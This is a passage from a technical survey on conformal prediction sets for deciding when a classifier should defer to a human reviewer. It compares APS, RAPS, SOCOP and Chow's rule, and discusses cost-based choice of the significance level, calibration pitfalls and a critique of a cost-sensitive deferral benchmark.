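A single cutoff applies equally to easy cases, where one label has a probability near 1, and hard ones, where the probability is spread over many labels. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, point out that such a cutoff can give poor coverage on some kinds of case, even when the true probabilities are known. They propose a score that other researchers call Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS). The method adds labels in order of probability, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches a threshold determined from the calibration set.

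The clinic's eczema photograph had probabilities of 0.62 for eczema, 0.21 for psoriasis and 0.12 for ringworm. If the probabilities in the set must total at least 0.90, eczema and psoriasis are not enough (0.83), so the set also includes ringworm (0.95). The same photograph produced a singleton with a cutoff of 0.30, but now it goes to the doctor with three candidates.

The total probability of the labels in an APS set usually exceeds the threshold, so APS sometimes drops the last label at random. If the top label has a probability of 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, APS drops that label one time in six and returns an empty set. A system that abstains on empty sets would then defer some cases at random.

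Romano and colleagues tested APS on simulated data with ten labels and a 90% coverage target, and looked for the slice of the data with the worst coverage. With probabilities from a support vector classifier, APS covered close to 90% even on that slice. Sets from a single cutoff fell well short, even when they were built from the true probabilities. The APS sets were slightly larger than the single-cutoff sets.

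Prediction sets can be much larger on problems with many labels. In *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) applied APS to ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, using nine standard neural networks. They calibrated on 20,000 images, tested on another 20,000 and repeated this 100 times. With a network called ResNet-152 and 90% coverage, the average APS set had 10.4 labels. Always returning the two or three most likely labels would have achieved the same coverage with an average of 2.63 labels.

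APS can produce large sets because the very small probabilities are noisy. A network may order its 50th and 200th most likely categories almost at random, and a correct label that far down has a cumulative score close to 1. A few such calibration images raise the threshold, which makes APS add many improbable labels to other sets.

Regularized Adaptive Prediction Sets (RAPS) adds a penalty to the cumulative score for each place a label ranks below a chosen position. If that position is 5, the sixth label gets one penalty and the seventh gets two. With RAPS, the average set size fell to 2.11 labels, again with 90% coverage.

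But deferrals can increase even when the average set size falls. In a separate experiment with the penalty starting after the fifth label, the average size fell from 11.2 with no penalty to 2.5 with a heavy one, while the share of images with two or more labels rose from 42% to 50%. The heavy penalty cut the sets for hard images to about five labels, so more of those sets missed the correct label. Keeping overall coverage at 90% then required a looser threshold, which added a second label to some easy images' sets that would otherwise have had only one.

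### A score designed to produce singletons

Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, start from the deferral rate instead. Their method, SOCOP, comes from the problem of choosing sets that minimise

P(size > 1) + λ E[size]

while keeping coverage at 1−α or more. The number λ, which is zero or greater, says how much one extra label matters compared with losing a singleton.

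They turn the coverage requirement into a price, η, that rewards each unit of probability a set includes. The cost of a set of k labels for a given case is then

(1 if k > 1, otherwise 0) + λk − η × (total probability of the k labels).

We can minimise this for each case separately. For a fixed k, the first two terms are the same whichever labels the set contains, so the best set is the k most probable labels. We then only need to find the best k.

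These are the costs for the eczema photograph with λ = 0.2, at two values of η:

| Labels in the set | Total probability | Cost at η = 4 | Cost at η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eczema | 0.62 | **−2.28** | −2.90 |
| + psoriasis | 0.83 | −1.92 | −2.75 |
| + ringworm | 0.95 | −2.20 | **−3.15** |
| + rosacea | 0.98 | −2.12 | −3.10 |
| + melanoma | 1.00 | −2.00 | −3.00 |

At η = 4, the set with the lowest total penalty is eczema alone, and at η = 5 it has three diagnoses. A set of two never has the lowest total, whatever the value of η. Moving from one label to two adds 1.2 to the size penalty, including the fixed penalty for losing a singleton, while a third label adds only 0.2 more. Once a photograph has to go to the doctor anyway, another plausible diagnosis is worth the small added penalty.

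As η rises, the best set can gain labels but never loses them. The nonconformity score of a label is the value of η at which it enters the set, so psoriasis and ringworm both score about 4.24 here. The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary split conformal prediction. Wang, Sun and Dobriban also show how to find all the scores for a case in a number of steps proportional to the number of labels.

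When λ is very large, the penalty for losing a singleton hardly matters, and the method returns least ambiguous sets. When λ = 0, labels after the second add no penalty, so a set with more than one label can include them all. The set therefore contains only the top label if that label's probability reaches a cutoff set by calibration, and every label otherwise, which is the same form as Chow's rule.

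A set that contains every possible answer always includes the correct one, so at λ = 0 the system acts wrongly whenever a set misses the correct answer. With a 95% coverage target, the system never defers if the model's top answer is right in well over 95% of cases.

Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) would probably regard this limit as the natural one. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* studies classifiers that answer some cases and reject the rest, and argues that least ambiguous sets solve a different problem and express this one poorly. The classifier should answer as many cases as possible while keeping wrong answers below a fixed share of all cases, so the number of labels attached to a rejected case doesn't matter. That seems right when the doctor ignores the set. But a doctor who wants a shortlist gets nothing from a set of 1,000 labels, which is why Wang, Sun and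 Dobriban keep λ above zero.

### Deferral rates on images and exam questions

They tested the method at 95% coverage on three benchmarks, averaging over 100 random splits of the data. For ImageNet, each split had 10,000 images for choosing λ, 20,000 for calibration and 20,000 for testing. They set λ at the "knee" of the curve, the point beyond which further cuts in the share of larger sets start to increase the average set size much more.

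TissueMNIST contains microscope images of kidney cells in eight classes. MMLU is a collection of exam questions with four options each, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, supplied a probability for each option. Each cell of the table gives the average set size, then the share of sets with more than one label:

| Method | ImageNet, ResNet152 | ImageNet, ViT-h-14 | TissueMNIST | MMLU |
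|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 3.16; 60.3% | 1.38; 31.4% | 2.84; 84.4% | 2.60; 77.9% |
| Least ambiguous | 2.27; 46.6% | 1.29; 22.4% | 2.65; 78.8% | 2.43; 67.5% |
| SOCOP | 2.48; 37.0% | 1.36; 17.5% | 2.85; 63.8% | 2.48; 58.7% |
| λ = 0 | 249; 24.9% | 136; 13.5% | 4.93; 56.2% | 2.63; 54.4% |

At most about 0.1% of sets were empty, so the percentages are practically deferral rates. With ResNet152 at the same coverage, deferrals ranged from 249 to 603 per 1,000 images, depending on how the sets were built. SOCOP deferred 96 fewer images per 1,000 than least ambiguous sets did, but its average set was about 0.2 labels larger. The λ = 0 rule deferred 121 fewer than SOCOP, but a quarter of its sets listed all 1,000 categories, which explains its average set size of 249.

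The choice of network mattered at least as much as the choice of score. Least ambiguous sets with ViT-h-14, a stronger classifier, deferred fewer images than any of the four methods with ResNet152. On MMLU, where a full set has four options, the λ = 0 rule's sets averaged only 0.2 more labels than least ambiguous sets, so there was little reason to use another rule if the aim was to defer less.

Some of the avoided deferrals become wrong actions, as in the example with labels A, B and C. Per 1,000 ImageNet images, the λ = 0 rule with ResNet152 acts on 751 and gets about 50 wrong, an error rate of 6.7% among the images it acts on. With least ambiguous sets, the system acts on 534 and gets fewer than 50 wrong, because some of the sets that miss the true label are deferred. A fairer comparison would raise α for the least ambiguous sets until both methods made the same number of wrong actions,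 and then count the deferrals. The gap would probably be smaller than in the table.

### Whether small sets deserve trust

A small set can leave out the right answer even though it looks like a confident prediction. *Size-stratified coverage* checks for this by grouping labelled test cases by set size and computing coverage within each group. For singletons, coverage is 1 minus the acted-on error rate, so this is the most important check for a system that acts on singletons.

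No method can guarantee coverage on every individual input, so Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues proposed measuring coverage within groups of similar set size as a practical substitute. A method with 90% coverage on every input would also have 90% coverage in every size group, so a group far from 90% shows that the method does not have 90% coverage on every input. But a method can have 90% coverage in every group without having it on every input, because higher coverage on easy cases can offset lower coverage on hard cases in the same group.

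They reported these results for ResNet-152 with 90% coverage overall, with no penalty (which is APS) and with the heavy penalty described above:

| Labels in the set | No penalty: share of images | No penalty: coverage | Heavy penalty: share of images | Heavy penalty: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 58% | 88% | 50% | 93% |
| 2–3 | 18% | 91% | 20% | 94% |
| 4–6 | 6% | 91% | 30% | 83% |
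| 7–10 | 3% | 93% | none | |
| 11–100 | 11% | 94% | none | |
| 101–1,000 | 3% | 97% | none | |

Without a penalty, the smallest sets were the least reliable, with a miss rate of 12% against 3% for the largest. Some of those misses were empty sets, on which a cautious system would abstain, so the singletons did somewhat better. The heavy penalty made the small sets more reliable, but 17% of the sets with four to six labels missed. A system using the heavy penalty would make fewer mistakes when it acted, but it would defer more often and hand over worse shortlists. With a penalty one-thousandth as strong, coverage was between 88% and 93% in every size group.

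Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues compare methods by the largest gap between any group's coverage and the target. For ResNet-152 at 90% coverage, the gap was 7.0 percentage points with APS and 4.1 with RAPS when they chose the RAPS penalty to make the gap small.

Wang, Sun and Dobriban computed the same number at 95% coverage, this time choosing the settings of RAPS and SOCOP to minimise it:

| Method, ImageNet with ResNet152 | Average size | More than one label | Largest gap, percentage points |
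|---|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 8.57 | 44.8% | 3.1 |
| SOCOP | 3.37 | 30.4% | 3.9 |
| λ = 0 | 251 | 25.0% | 5.0 |
| Least ambiguous | 2.28 | 46.7% | 19.7 |

The gap of 5.0 for λ = 0 is harmless because it comes from the full sets, which have 100% coverage instead of 95%. The gap of 19.7 for least ambiguous sets must be a shortfall, since coverage can't exceed the target by more than 5 points. In one size group, the right label was missing from about a quarter of the sets.

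That group must be among the larger sets, which go to a person. Singletons made up 53% of the sets, so even if every permitted miss had fallen on them, the formula from the previous section would limit their error rate to about 9.4%. An expert who picked only from the labels in the larger sets would be wrong at least a quarter of the time in that group, however skilled. A clinic would overlook this problem if it checked only the singletons, but it might reject a method whose singletons were acceptably accurate if it considered only the largest gap.

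Equal coverage on every input may not be the right goal when cases are nearly unambiguous. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues point out that a perfect model, which always identifies the right label, could have exactly 90% coverage on each image only by returning an empty set 10% of the time. They suggest requiring at least the target coverage among sets of each size instead. A system that defers then doesn't have to discard answers that are certain to be right.

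### Tolerating sets of up to k labels

Sometimes a set of two is nearly as useful as a singleton. Wang, Sun and Dobriban give the example of an organisation with two employees who can each check one output. In such cases, the method applies the fixed penalty of 1 only to sets with more than k labels, where k is the largest size the user can handle. The objective becomes P(size > k) + λ E[size].

For the eczema photograph with k = 2 and λ = 0.2, psoriasis now enters the set at η of about 0.95 instead of 4.24, because the penalty no longer applies to a second label. At λ = 0, the set contains either the top k labels or every label, depending on the total probability of the top k.

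A clinic could use this if it had a cheap routine for telling two diagnoses apart, such as a lab test that a nurse can order. The software would send photographs with one or two candidate diagnoses to that routine and the rest to the doctor. Coverage then ensures that at most a share α of all photographs go to the routine without the right diagnosis among their candidates. It does not guarantee that the test will pick the right one.

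### Interval width when the answer is a number

When a model predicts a number, such as a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray, the prediction set is usually an interval, and its width takes the place of set size. A system can report the estimate when the interval is narrow and refer the X-ray to a radiologist when it is wide.

Deferring cases with wide intervals only works with a suitable score. With the simplest score, the distance between the prediction and the true value, every interval extends by the same threshold on either side of the prediction. All intervals are then equally wide, so the system would defer either everything or nothing. Other scores start from a model that estimates a lower and an upper limit for each case, which lets the width vary.

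*From Conformal Predictions to Confidence Regions* (Guille-Escuret and Ndiaye, 2024) analyses the rule of predicting only when the interval is shorter than a chosen length. It assumes that the outcome is a fixed function of the input plus random noise. It also assumes that, for every input, the noise has a probability of at least b of being zero or more, and a probability of at least b of being zero or less. If the noise has a median of zero, b is 0.5.

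The interval contains the outcome with probability at least 1−α, and they show that it contains the noise-free value with probability at least 1−α/b. It therefore contains both with probability at least 1 − (1 + 1/b)α, and when it does, the noise (the difference between them) is no larger than the interval's length. With b = 0.5 and α = 0.05, this happens at least 85% of the time. This supports reading a short interval as a sign of low noise, but the 85% is an average over all cases and need not hold for those with short intervals.

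There is evidence that selecting by width can go wrong in this way. In *Selective Prediction Intervals*, Rubi and Katz (2026) trained neural networks on 18 tabular datasets to produce 95% intervals, without a conformal guarantee. They measured how well width predicts two kinds of failure, using the chance that a failed case has a wider interval than a successful one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The median was 0.72 for estimates that were far from the truth but whose intervals still contained it. It was 0.38 for intervals that missed the truth, so misses tended to happen in the narrower intervals.

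When the system kept roughly the narrowest 70% of intervals, about 11% of those missed the true value, more than twice the intended 5%. Rubi and Katz also trained part of the network to decide when to abstain. At about the same deferral rate, only 5.4% of the intervals it kept missed, though they were typically 9% wider than those selected by width. The learned rule had only a small advantage on datasets where the noise level was about the same everywhere, and it has no finite-sample guarantee either.

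## Choosing the significance level from the costs of errors and deferrals

Average set size and the deferral rate describe how a system behaves at a given α, but a clinic can't choose α from them alone. The choice also depends on how much worse a wrong automatic answer is than one more photograph in the doctor's queue.

### Chow's rule

Let C be the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a deferral. A right action costs nothing, and for now the doctor who receives a deferred case is always right. If the top answer has probability p, acting on it costs (1 − p)C on average, while deferring costs c. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)C is at most c, which means

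p ≥ 1 − c/C.

This is Chow's rule with the cutoff specified. If an error is five times as bad as a deferral, the system should act when its probability of being correct is at least 0.80. If an error is 50 times as bad, the cutoff is 0.98. Only the ratio matters, so the clinic has to decide how many extra reviews it would accept to avoid one wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't have to put a price on that diagnosis.

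With two labels, the top probability is never below 0.5, so a system should never defer if an error costs less than twice as much as a deferral. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need exact probabilities away from the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.80, for example, the system answers whether the top probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

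Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) also shows how to calculate the error rate from the deferral rate. If a clinic lowers the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.79, the software gets 20% to 21% of the newly answered photographs wrong, so ten fewer deferrals mean about two more errors. The clinic can add up these steps, starting from a system that defers everything, to get the error rate at any cutoff without knowing the correct answers.

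This assumes that p is the true probability of being right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that nobody has exact probabilities in practice. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) show that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and propose a separate cutoff for each class. If a model is overconfident but ranks cases correctly by risk, moving the cutoff is enough. Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that recalibrating the probabilities can't correct a wrong ranking.

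Another option is to train a second model to decide when to abstain. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri argue that a confidence cutoff is generally not the best rule unless the classifier is the best possible one, as Mao (2025) recounts in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*.

A second model doesn't always help, though. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) worked with a classifier that uses weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River is above 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100 times the cost of a review, and the cost of a false alarm at three times. Their second model estimated the risk of error from several signals, including whether a conformal set contained both answers.

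On 1,208 test days, the average daily cost was equivalent to 0.416 reviews for Chow's rule and 0.567 for the second model. The second model was slightly better at ranking the errors, but it sent 44% of days to review, against 31% for Chow's rule. Deciding whether to trust a "safe" prediction required the second model to identify risks of about 1%, and it was trained on only 1,195 days. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other classifiers, the second model did better than Chow's rule on six.

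### Where the singleton rule disagrees

The singleton rule compares both the top answer and the runner-up with the inclusion cutoff, whereas Chow's rule considers only the top answer. With an inclusion cutoff of 0.30, as in the skin example at α = 0.10, this can produce odd decisions:

| Probabilities of the answers | Answers in the set | Singleton rule | Risk of error if the system acts |
|---|---|---|---|
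| 0.40, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 | 1 | act | 60% |
| 0.68, 0.31, 0.01 | 2 | defer | 32% |

The system acts on the riskier case and defers the safer one. Acting on the riskier case makes sense only if a deferral costs at least 60% as much as an error, and deferring the safer one makes sense only if a deferral costs at most 32% as much, so no costs could justify both decisions.

The first case isn't deferred because its remaining probability is spread over three answers, none of which reaches 0.30. This can't happen with two labels, because an inclusion cutoff of 0.30 then excludes the runner-up exactly when the top answer's probability is above 0.70. In that case, the singleton rule is Chow's rule with c/C = 0.30. The two rules also agree for any number of labels if the inclusion cutoff is above 0.5, because no set can then contain two answers. With many labels and a lower cutoff, a clinic that wants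 Chow's ordering can use SOCOP with λ = 0.

### Costs at three significance levels

A clinic that keeps the singleton rule can still choose α by cost. In an invented example, the software's top answer is wrong on 140 of 1,000 photographs and no set is empty. The table shows the results for three values of α and for the two extreme policies. The total cost is c per deferral plus C per missed error, with c = 1.

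| Policy | Deferred | Missed errors | False abstentions | Cost if C = 2 | Cost if C = 5 | Cost if C = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 0 | 140 | 0 | 280 | 700 | 7,000 |
| α = 0.10 | 150 | 80 | 90 | **310** | 550 | 4,150 |
| α = 0.05 | 350 | 35 | 245 | 420 | **525** | 2,100 |
| α = 0.01 | 700 | 6 | 566 | 712 | 730 | **1,000** |
| Defer everything | 1,000 | 0 | 860 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

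The cheapest of the three significance levels is in bold. It falls from 0.10 to 0.05 to 0.01 as errors become more expensive. False abstentions add no further cost because the clinic has already paid for each one as a deferral.

The levels are worth comparing with the two extreme policies, answering everything and deferring everything. At C = 2, letting the software answer everything would cost the clinic 280 instead of 310. At C = 50, the strictest level costs exactly as much as sending every photograph to the doctor, because the software is wrong on 2% of the 300 photographs it answers, and those six errors, at 50 reviews each, cancel the 300 reviews saved.

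Going from no deferrals to α = 0.10 takes 150 reviews and avoids 60 errors, or 2.5 reviews per avoided error. The step from there to 0.05 takes about 4.4 reviews per avoided error, and the step to 0.01 takes about 12. Deferring the last 300 photographs avoids six more errors, at 50 reviews each. A clinic that can't name an exact C can usually say which two of these ratios C falls between, and that is enough to pick a level. For example, any C between about 4.4 and 12 leads to 0.05.

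### When the person also makes mistakes

If the doctor gets 10% of deferred cases wrong, and these errors cost as much as the software's, a deferral costs c + 0.1C. At C = 50, this raises the cost of a deferral from 1 to 6. The totals become 4,900 at α = 0.10, 3,850 at 0.05 and 4,500 at 0.01, so the best of the three levels moves back from 0.01 to 0.05.

The stricter level is now worse even if reviews are free. Tightening α from 0.05 to 0.01 sends the doctor 350 more photographs. The doctor gets 35 of them wrong, while the software would have got 29 wrong. At C = 5, a deferral costs 1.5 and the best level moves from 0.05 to 0.10.

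Yu and colleagues state that deferring a group of cases raises accuracy only if the person is more accurate on that group than the model. In the example, the software is right on about 92% of the extra 350 photographs, so a doctor who is right 90% of the time can't improve on it. For one group of days in the river study, Yu and colleagues calculated that a reviewer needed to be right at least 93.05% of the time. In the experiment, the break-even accuracy was between 90% and 95%.

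If the person who handles deferred cases has error rate e, the cutoff in Chow's rule falls to 1 − e − c/C. With C = 50, c = 1 and e = 0.1, the system should act when its probability of being correct is at least 0.88, instead of 0.98. A constant 10% error rate is a simplification, because cases that are hard for the system may also be hard for the person.

### When some errors cost more than others

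In the river study, missing a warm day cost 100 and a false alarm cost 3, so Chow's rule needs two cutoffs. With a perfect reviewer, an automatic "safe" is worthwhile only if the probability of a warm day is at most 1/100, and an automatic "warm" only if the probability of a safe day is at most 1/3. All other days should go to review.

With an imperfect reviewer, the kind of mistake matters too. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time on both warm and safe days, the first cutoff rises only from 1% to about 1.4%, because most days near it are safe and a mistake there is usually a low-cost false alarm. But reviewing any day the classifier predicts to be warm is no longer worthwhile, because wrongly clearing one has a cost of 100.

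Class-specific conformal thresholds can reproduce the two cutoffs. The set contains only "safe" when the probability of "warm" is too low for inclusion, so the inclusion cutoff should be 1% for "warm" and 33% for "safe". Using the same α for both classes would give these cutoffs only by coincidence, so the user has to choose a separate α for each class.

The two inclusion cutoffs also determine whether deferral is ever worthwhile. If c divided by the cost of a miss and c divided by the cost of a false alarm add up to 1 or more, no probability lies between the two cutoffs, and the system should always act. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) describes the same boundary for conformal sets. If the inclusion cutoffs add up to less than 1, some sets can contain both labels but none can be empty. If they add up to more than 1, some sets can be empty but none can contain both labels.

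Zwart also turns the problem round and asks for which costs acting on singletons is the cheapest policy, given only the set. An example comes from Tox21, a collection of toxicity tests on chemical compounds, with class-specific thresholds and a target of 90% coverage. The rates that Zwart reports for one of the tests imply the following:

| Set | Share of compounds | Share of these that are toxic |
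|---|---|---|
| Only "non-toxic" | 59.2% | 1.9% |
| Only "toxic" | 17.6% | 60% |
| Both | 23.2% | 13% |

About 40% of the compounds that the software would label "toxic" are harmless, so acting on that label is better than deferring only if a false alarm costs at most about 2.5 times as much as a deferral. Acting on the "non-toxic" label is better than deferring only if a miss costs at most about 54 times as much as a deferral. Deferring the sets with both labels is worthwhile only if a false alarm costs at least 1.15 times as much as a deferral and a miss at least 7.5 times as much. If a false alarm cost three times as much as a deferral, the chemist should also send the "toxic" sets to review, even though each contains only one label and class-specific coverage is on target.

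### Tuning on one set of data and calibrating on another

To build a table like the clinic's, the user needs labelled cases that were not used in training. A sound procedure is to divide them into three parts.

1. Use the first part for tuning. Compute thresholds for a range of α values on half of it, count deferrals and missed errors on the other half, and choose the α with the lowest total cost.
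2. Use the second part for calibration. Compute the final threshold at the chosen α, and then leave it alone.
3. Use the third part as an audit, to estimate how often the finished system defers and how often it is wrong.

The first step is easier with a plot of the joint error rate against the deferral rate, where each α gives one point. Points with the same total cost lie on a straight line with slope −c/C, where c is the cost of a deferral and C is the cost of an error. The best α is the one whose point lies on the lowest such line.

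The range of α should be wide, because the deferral rate can rise again at large α, as it did for the qsar-biodeg compounds. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) tested a system that passed uncertain cases to one of several experts. The deferral rate rose again at large α with least ambiguous sets, but not with APS or RAPS. Over a range of intermediate values of α, the combined system was more accurate than either the model or the best expert alone.

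The calibration data have to be separate from the data used to choose α, because the coverage guarantee applies to an α fixed in advance. *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction* (Sarkar and Kuchibhotla, 2023) describes an analyst who computes 95% prediction sets, finds that most contain both labels, and switches to 80%. The analyst can no longer claim 80% coverage, because the choice of 80% depended on the sets already computed.

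Suppose a clinic tries 20 levels on its calibration photographs and keeps the one with the lowest total cost of errors and deferrals. By chance, the photographs will contain too few high scores near some of the thresholds. Those thresholds will be too low, so the prediction sets will be small and fewer cases will be deferred, which makes the corresponding levels look less costly. The clinic is therefore more likely to pick a level where coverage will fall short on new patients.

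Checking the calibration photographs again can't show whether the batch was typical or unusually easy. With 99 photographs and α = 0.10, exactly nine score above the threshold either way. Zwart shows that this fixed count makes the results for different calibration cases depend on each other. Error bars that treat them as independent can be too narrow.

The same problem arises when someone uses the calibration data to choose between models. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) describes Yang and Kuchibhotla's remedy, which is to select the model on one part of the data and compute the threshold on the rest. This restores coverage but leaves fewer cases for each task. If a clinic with 999 photographs uses 500 for tuning, the standard deviation of its coverage at α = 0.05 rises from about 0.7 to about 1 percentage point.

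A clinic with too little data to split can ask for a guarantee that holds at every α at once. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla get one by adding a safety margin to the threshold. In its simplest form, the share of calibration scores at or below the threshold must be at least

1 − α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The user can then look at the sets and change α freely. With 999 photographs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so a promise of 95% coverage requires a threshold above 99.3% of the calibration scores. At α = 0.01, the margin leaves a finite threshold only with more than 18,000 photographs.

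*Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) and *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) use *e-values* instead, which let α vary from case to case. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 when the candidate answer is right. One example is the candidate's nonconformity score divided by the average of all n+1 scores. A candidate is excluded if its e-value is at least 1/α. So if each exclusion of the right answer counts as 1/α and every other case as zero, the average is at most 1, however the user chose α. A miss counts for more when α is small, so the guarantee holds even if the user promises high coverage on the cases most likely to be missed.

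*Backward Conformal Prediction* uses this freedom to fix the set size and let α vary. A clinic could ask for one diagnosis per photograph and defer when the α needed is too large. But the simple e-value above can be very cautious. If the right answers have an average score of 0.15, even the maximum score of 1 is less than seven times the average, and excluding a diagnosis at α = 0.10 takes a score ten times the average. No diagnosis could be excluded, so every photograph would go to the doctor. Scores without an upper limit avoid this problem.

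The audit is useful even after careful tuning, because the final threshold comes from new data and will differ somewhat from the tuned one. In Zwart's simulations with 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, coverage over the next 100 cases was below 90% about 41% of the time. For the audit, Zwart counts how often each possible prediction set occurs with each true label. With two labels, this gives eight counts, from which the user can calculate the deferral rate, both kinds of error and the cost.

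If an audit of 1,000 photographs finds 35 missed errors, the standard 95% interval for the joint error rate runs from about 2.5% to 4.8%. At C = 5, the two ends of that interval differ by the equivalent of more than 110 reviews per 1,000 photographs. The interval is valid for one finished system and a quantity chosen beforehand. If the clinic audits 20 versions and keeps the best, the audit becomes part of tuning and the interval no longer applies. Where there is no data for an audit, Zwart suggests leaving out each calibration case in turn, recomputing the threshold, and testing it on the omitted case. The results were close to those of a real audit, but Zwart recommends them only for planning.

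### When reviewers have limited time

Many organisations can't say what an error costs but know how many cases their staff can handle. They can cap the deferral rate and minimise the number or cost of errors within that limit. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* credits this *bounded-abstention* model to Pietraszek and proposes a version with two caps that doesn't require the user to state any costs.

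If the doctor in the example can review only 200 of every 1,000 photographs, α = 0.10 is the only one of the three levels that fits, even when an error is as bad as 50 reviews. The combined burden of errors and reviews is then equivalent to 4,150 reviews, instead of 1,000 without the limit. With room for 350 reviews, the clinic could use α = 0.05 and avoid 45 more errors, which is a strong argument for hiring another doctor. The clinic can check whether a level fits the limit without knowing the right answers, by counting the sets that aren't singletons.

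At α = 0.10, 50 of the 200 review places go unused. The clinic could try values of α between 0.05 and 0.10, or rank the cases. Yu and colleagues prove that with room for k reviews, the policy with the lowest expected cost defers the k cases with the largest expected saving, leaving out any where review would cost more than it saves. Each extra place then saves no more than the one before it. Ranking requires good estimates of the risk in each case and is easiest when cases arrive in batches.

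A cap on the average deferral rate doesn't prevent a backlog. If 1,000 photographs arrive each day and the software defers 35% of them, five doctors who each review 60 a day fall behind by 50 photographs daily. Six doctors can just keep up, but waiting times will be long because they have almost no spare capacity. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) suggests raising α when review capacity runs short. A higher α also permits more misses, at a time when the doctors are least able to catch them. If staff change α in response to the queue, it is no longer fixed in advance, so the ordinary guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

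### A benchmark with costs and human review

In July 2026, Singh and colleagues published a large benchmark of conformal deferral with unequal costs. They used 15 public datasets with two labels, including card fraud, truck failures and hospital readmissions. The rare label made up between 0.17% and 30% of cases. They combined seven kinds of classifier with three ways of treating the probabilities and ran each combination on every dataset with ten random seeds, for 3,150 runs. They assigned a cost of 1 to a false alarm and 10 to a miss, and set α to 0.10.

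The clearest result came from giving each class its own threshold. With a single threshold, the sets contained the rare label in only 30.5% of the cases where it was correct, compared with 92.2% with class-specific thresholds. For truck failures, which made up 1.7% of the data, the figure rose from 0.8% to 89.8% with one type of model. The theory predicts a shortfall with a single threshold, but its size here shows that such a threshold can be useless for the cases that matter most.

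The evidence on costs is much harder to interpret. This table gives the averages that Singh and colleagues report, and its last column adds a price of 0.5 for each deferral:

| Method | Deferral rate | Reported cost | Cost with review at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff chosen by cost, no deferral | 0% | 0.340 | 0.34 |
| Single conformal threshold | 12.5% | 0.413 | 0.48 |
| Class-specific thresholds | 38.3% | 0.143 | 0.33 |
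| "Cost-controlled" class-specific thresholds | 71.9% | 0.021 | 0.38 |

The reported costs must leave out review, because the last method defers 71.9% of cases and a total cost of 0.021 would otherwise mean that each review costs less than 0.03. Once a review costs half as much as a false alarm, plain class-specific thresholds cost about as much as never deferring, and the "cost-controlled" version costs more than either. The only rule the paper defines is to defer whenever the prediction set isn't a singleton, and it doesn't explain how the "cost-controlled" version differs from that.

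Elsewhere, Singh and colleagues report a total cost of 0.313 for the cost-controlled method when each review costs 0.5, which is 38.6% less than the cost-based cutoff. But reviewing 71.9% of cases at 0.5 each would cost 0.36 before counting any errors. They also give the cost of the cutoff method as 0.510 in this comparison but 0.340 in their table. Class-specific deferral would save about a third compared with the higher figure and almost nothing compared with the lower one.

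They also calculate a *break-even review cost*, above which deferral no longer reduces the total cost. It equals the saving in error costs divided by the deferral rate. In their analysis, it rises from 0.82 when a miss costs 5 to 4.35 when a miss costs 50. The second number can't be a sensible limit, because a false alarm costs only 1. Instead of reviewing uncertain cases at 4.35 each, the system could assign the rare label to all of them, at a cost of at most 1 each. Deferral looks worthwhile at 4.35 only because the method it is compared with makes many misses, each costing 50.

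The results on recalibrating the probabilities also conflict. According to the paper's text, isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, reduced deferrals for random forests by 6.8 percentage points, but the table shows an increase from 26.2% to 41.3%.

The benchmark used no human reviewers. Singh and colleagues assumed that reviewers were either perfect or wrong at a constant rate, and found that deferral still saved money if reviewers were wrong less than 18% of the time. They kept α at 0.10 in every run, so the benchmark doesn't test whether choosing α from the costs would have done better.

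## Whether to decide from a set or from a probability

Chow's rule and the singleton rule both choose between acting on the top answer and deferring. Clinicians often have a third option, such as a biopsy, that is reasonable whichever of two diagnoses is right. The size of the prediction set is then a poor guide, because the best choice depends on how each option would turn out under each diagnosis in the set.

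Suppose the software examines a photograph of a mole and returns the set {benign, melanoma}. In this invented example, the clinic gives each option a *utility* for each diagnosis, where higher is better:

| Option | If benign | If melanoma | Worst case | Average if melanoma has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the patient home | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9.80 |
| Biopsy | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7.02 |
| Defer to the doctor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |

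Deferral to a person is one of the possible actions here. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, describes scoring it with either a fixed penalty or the utility of the person's final decision.

The *worst-case rule* finds each option's lowest utility over the diagnoses in the set, then picks the option whose lowest utility is highest. Here that option is the biopsy, with a lowest utility of 7, so a set with two diagnoses need not lead to deferral. The *expected-utility rule* weights each utility by the probability of the diagnosis. With a 2% chance of melanoma, the choice under this rule is to send the patient home, and it changes to a biopsy only when the chance reaches 3/11, or about 27%.

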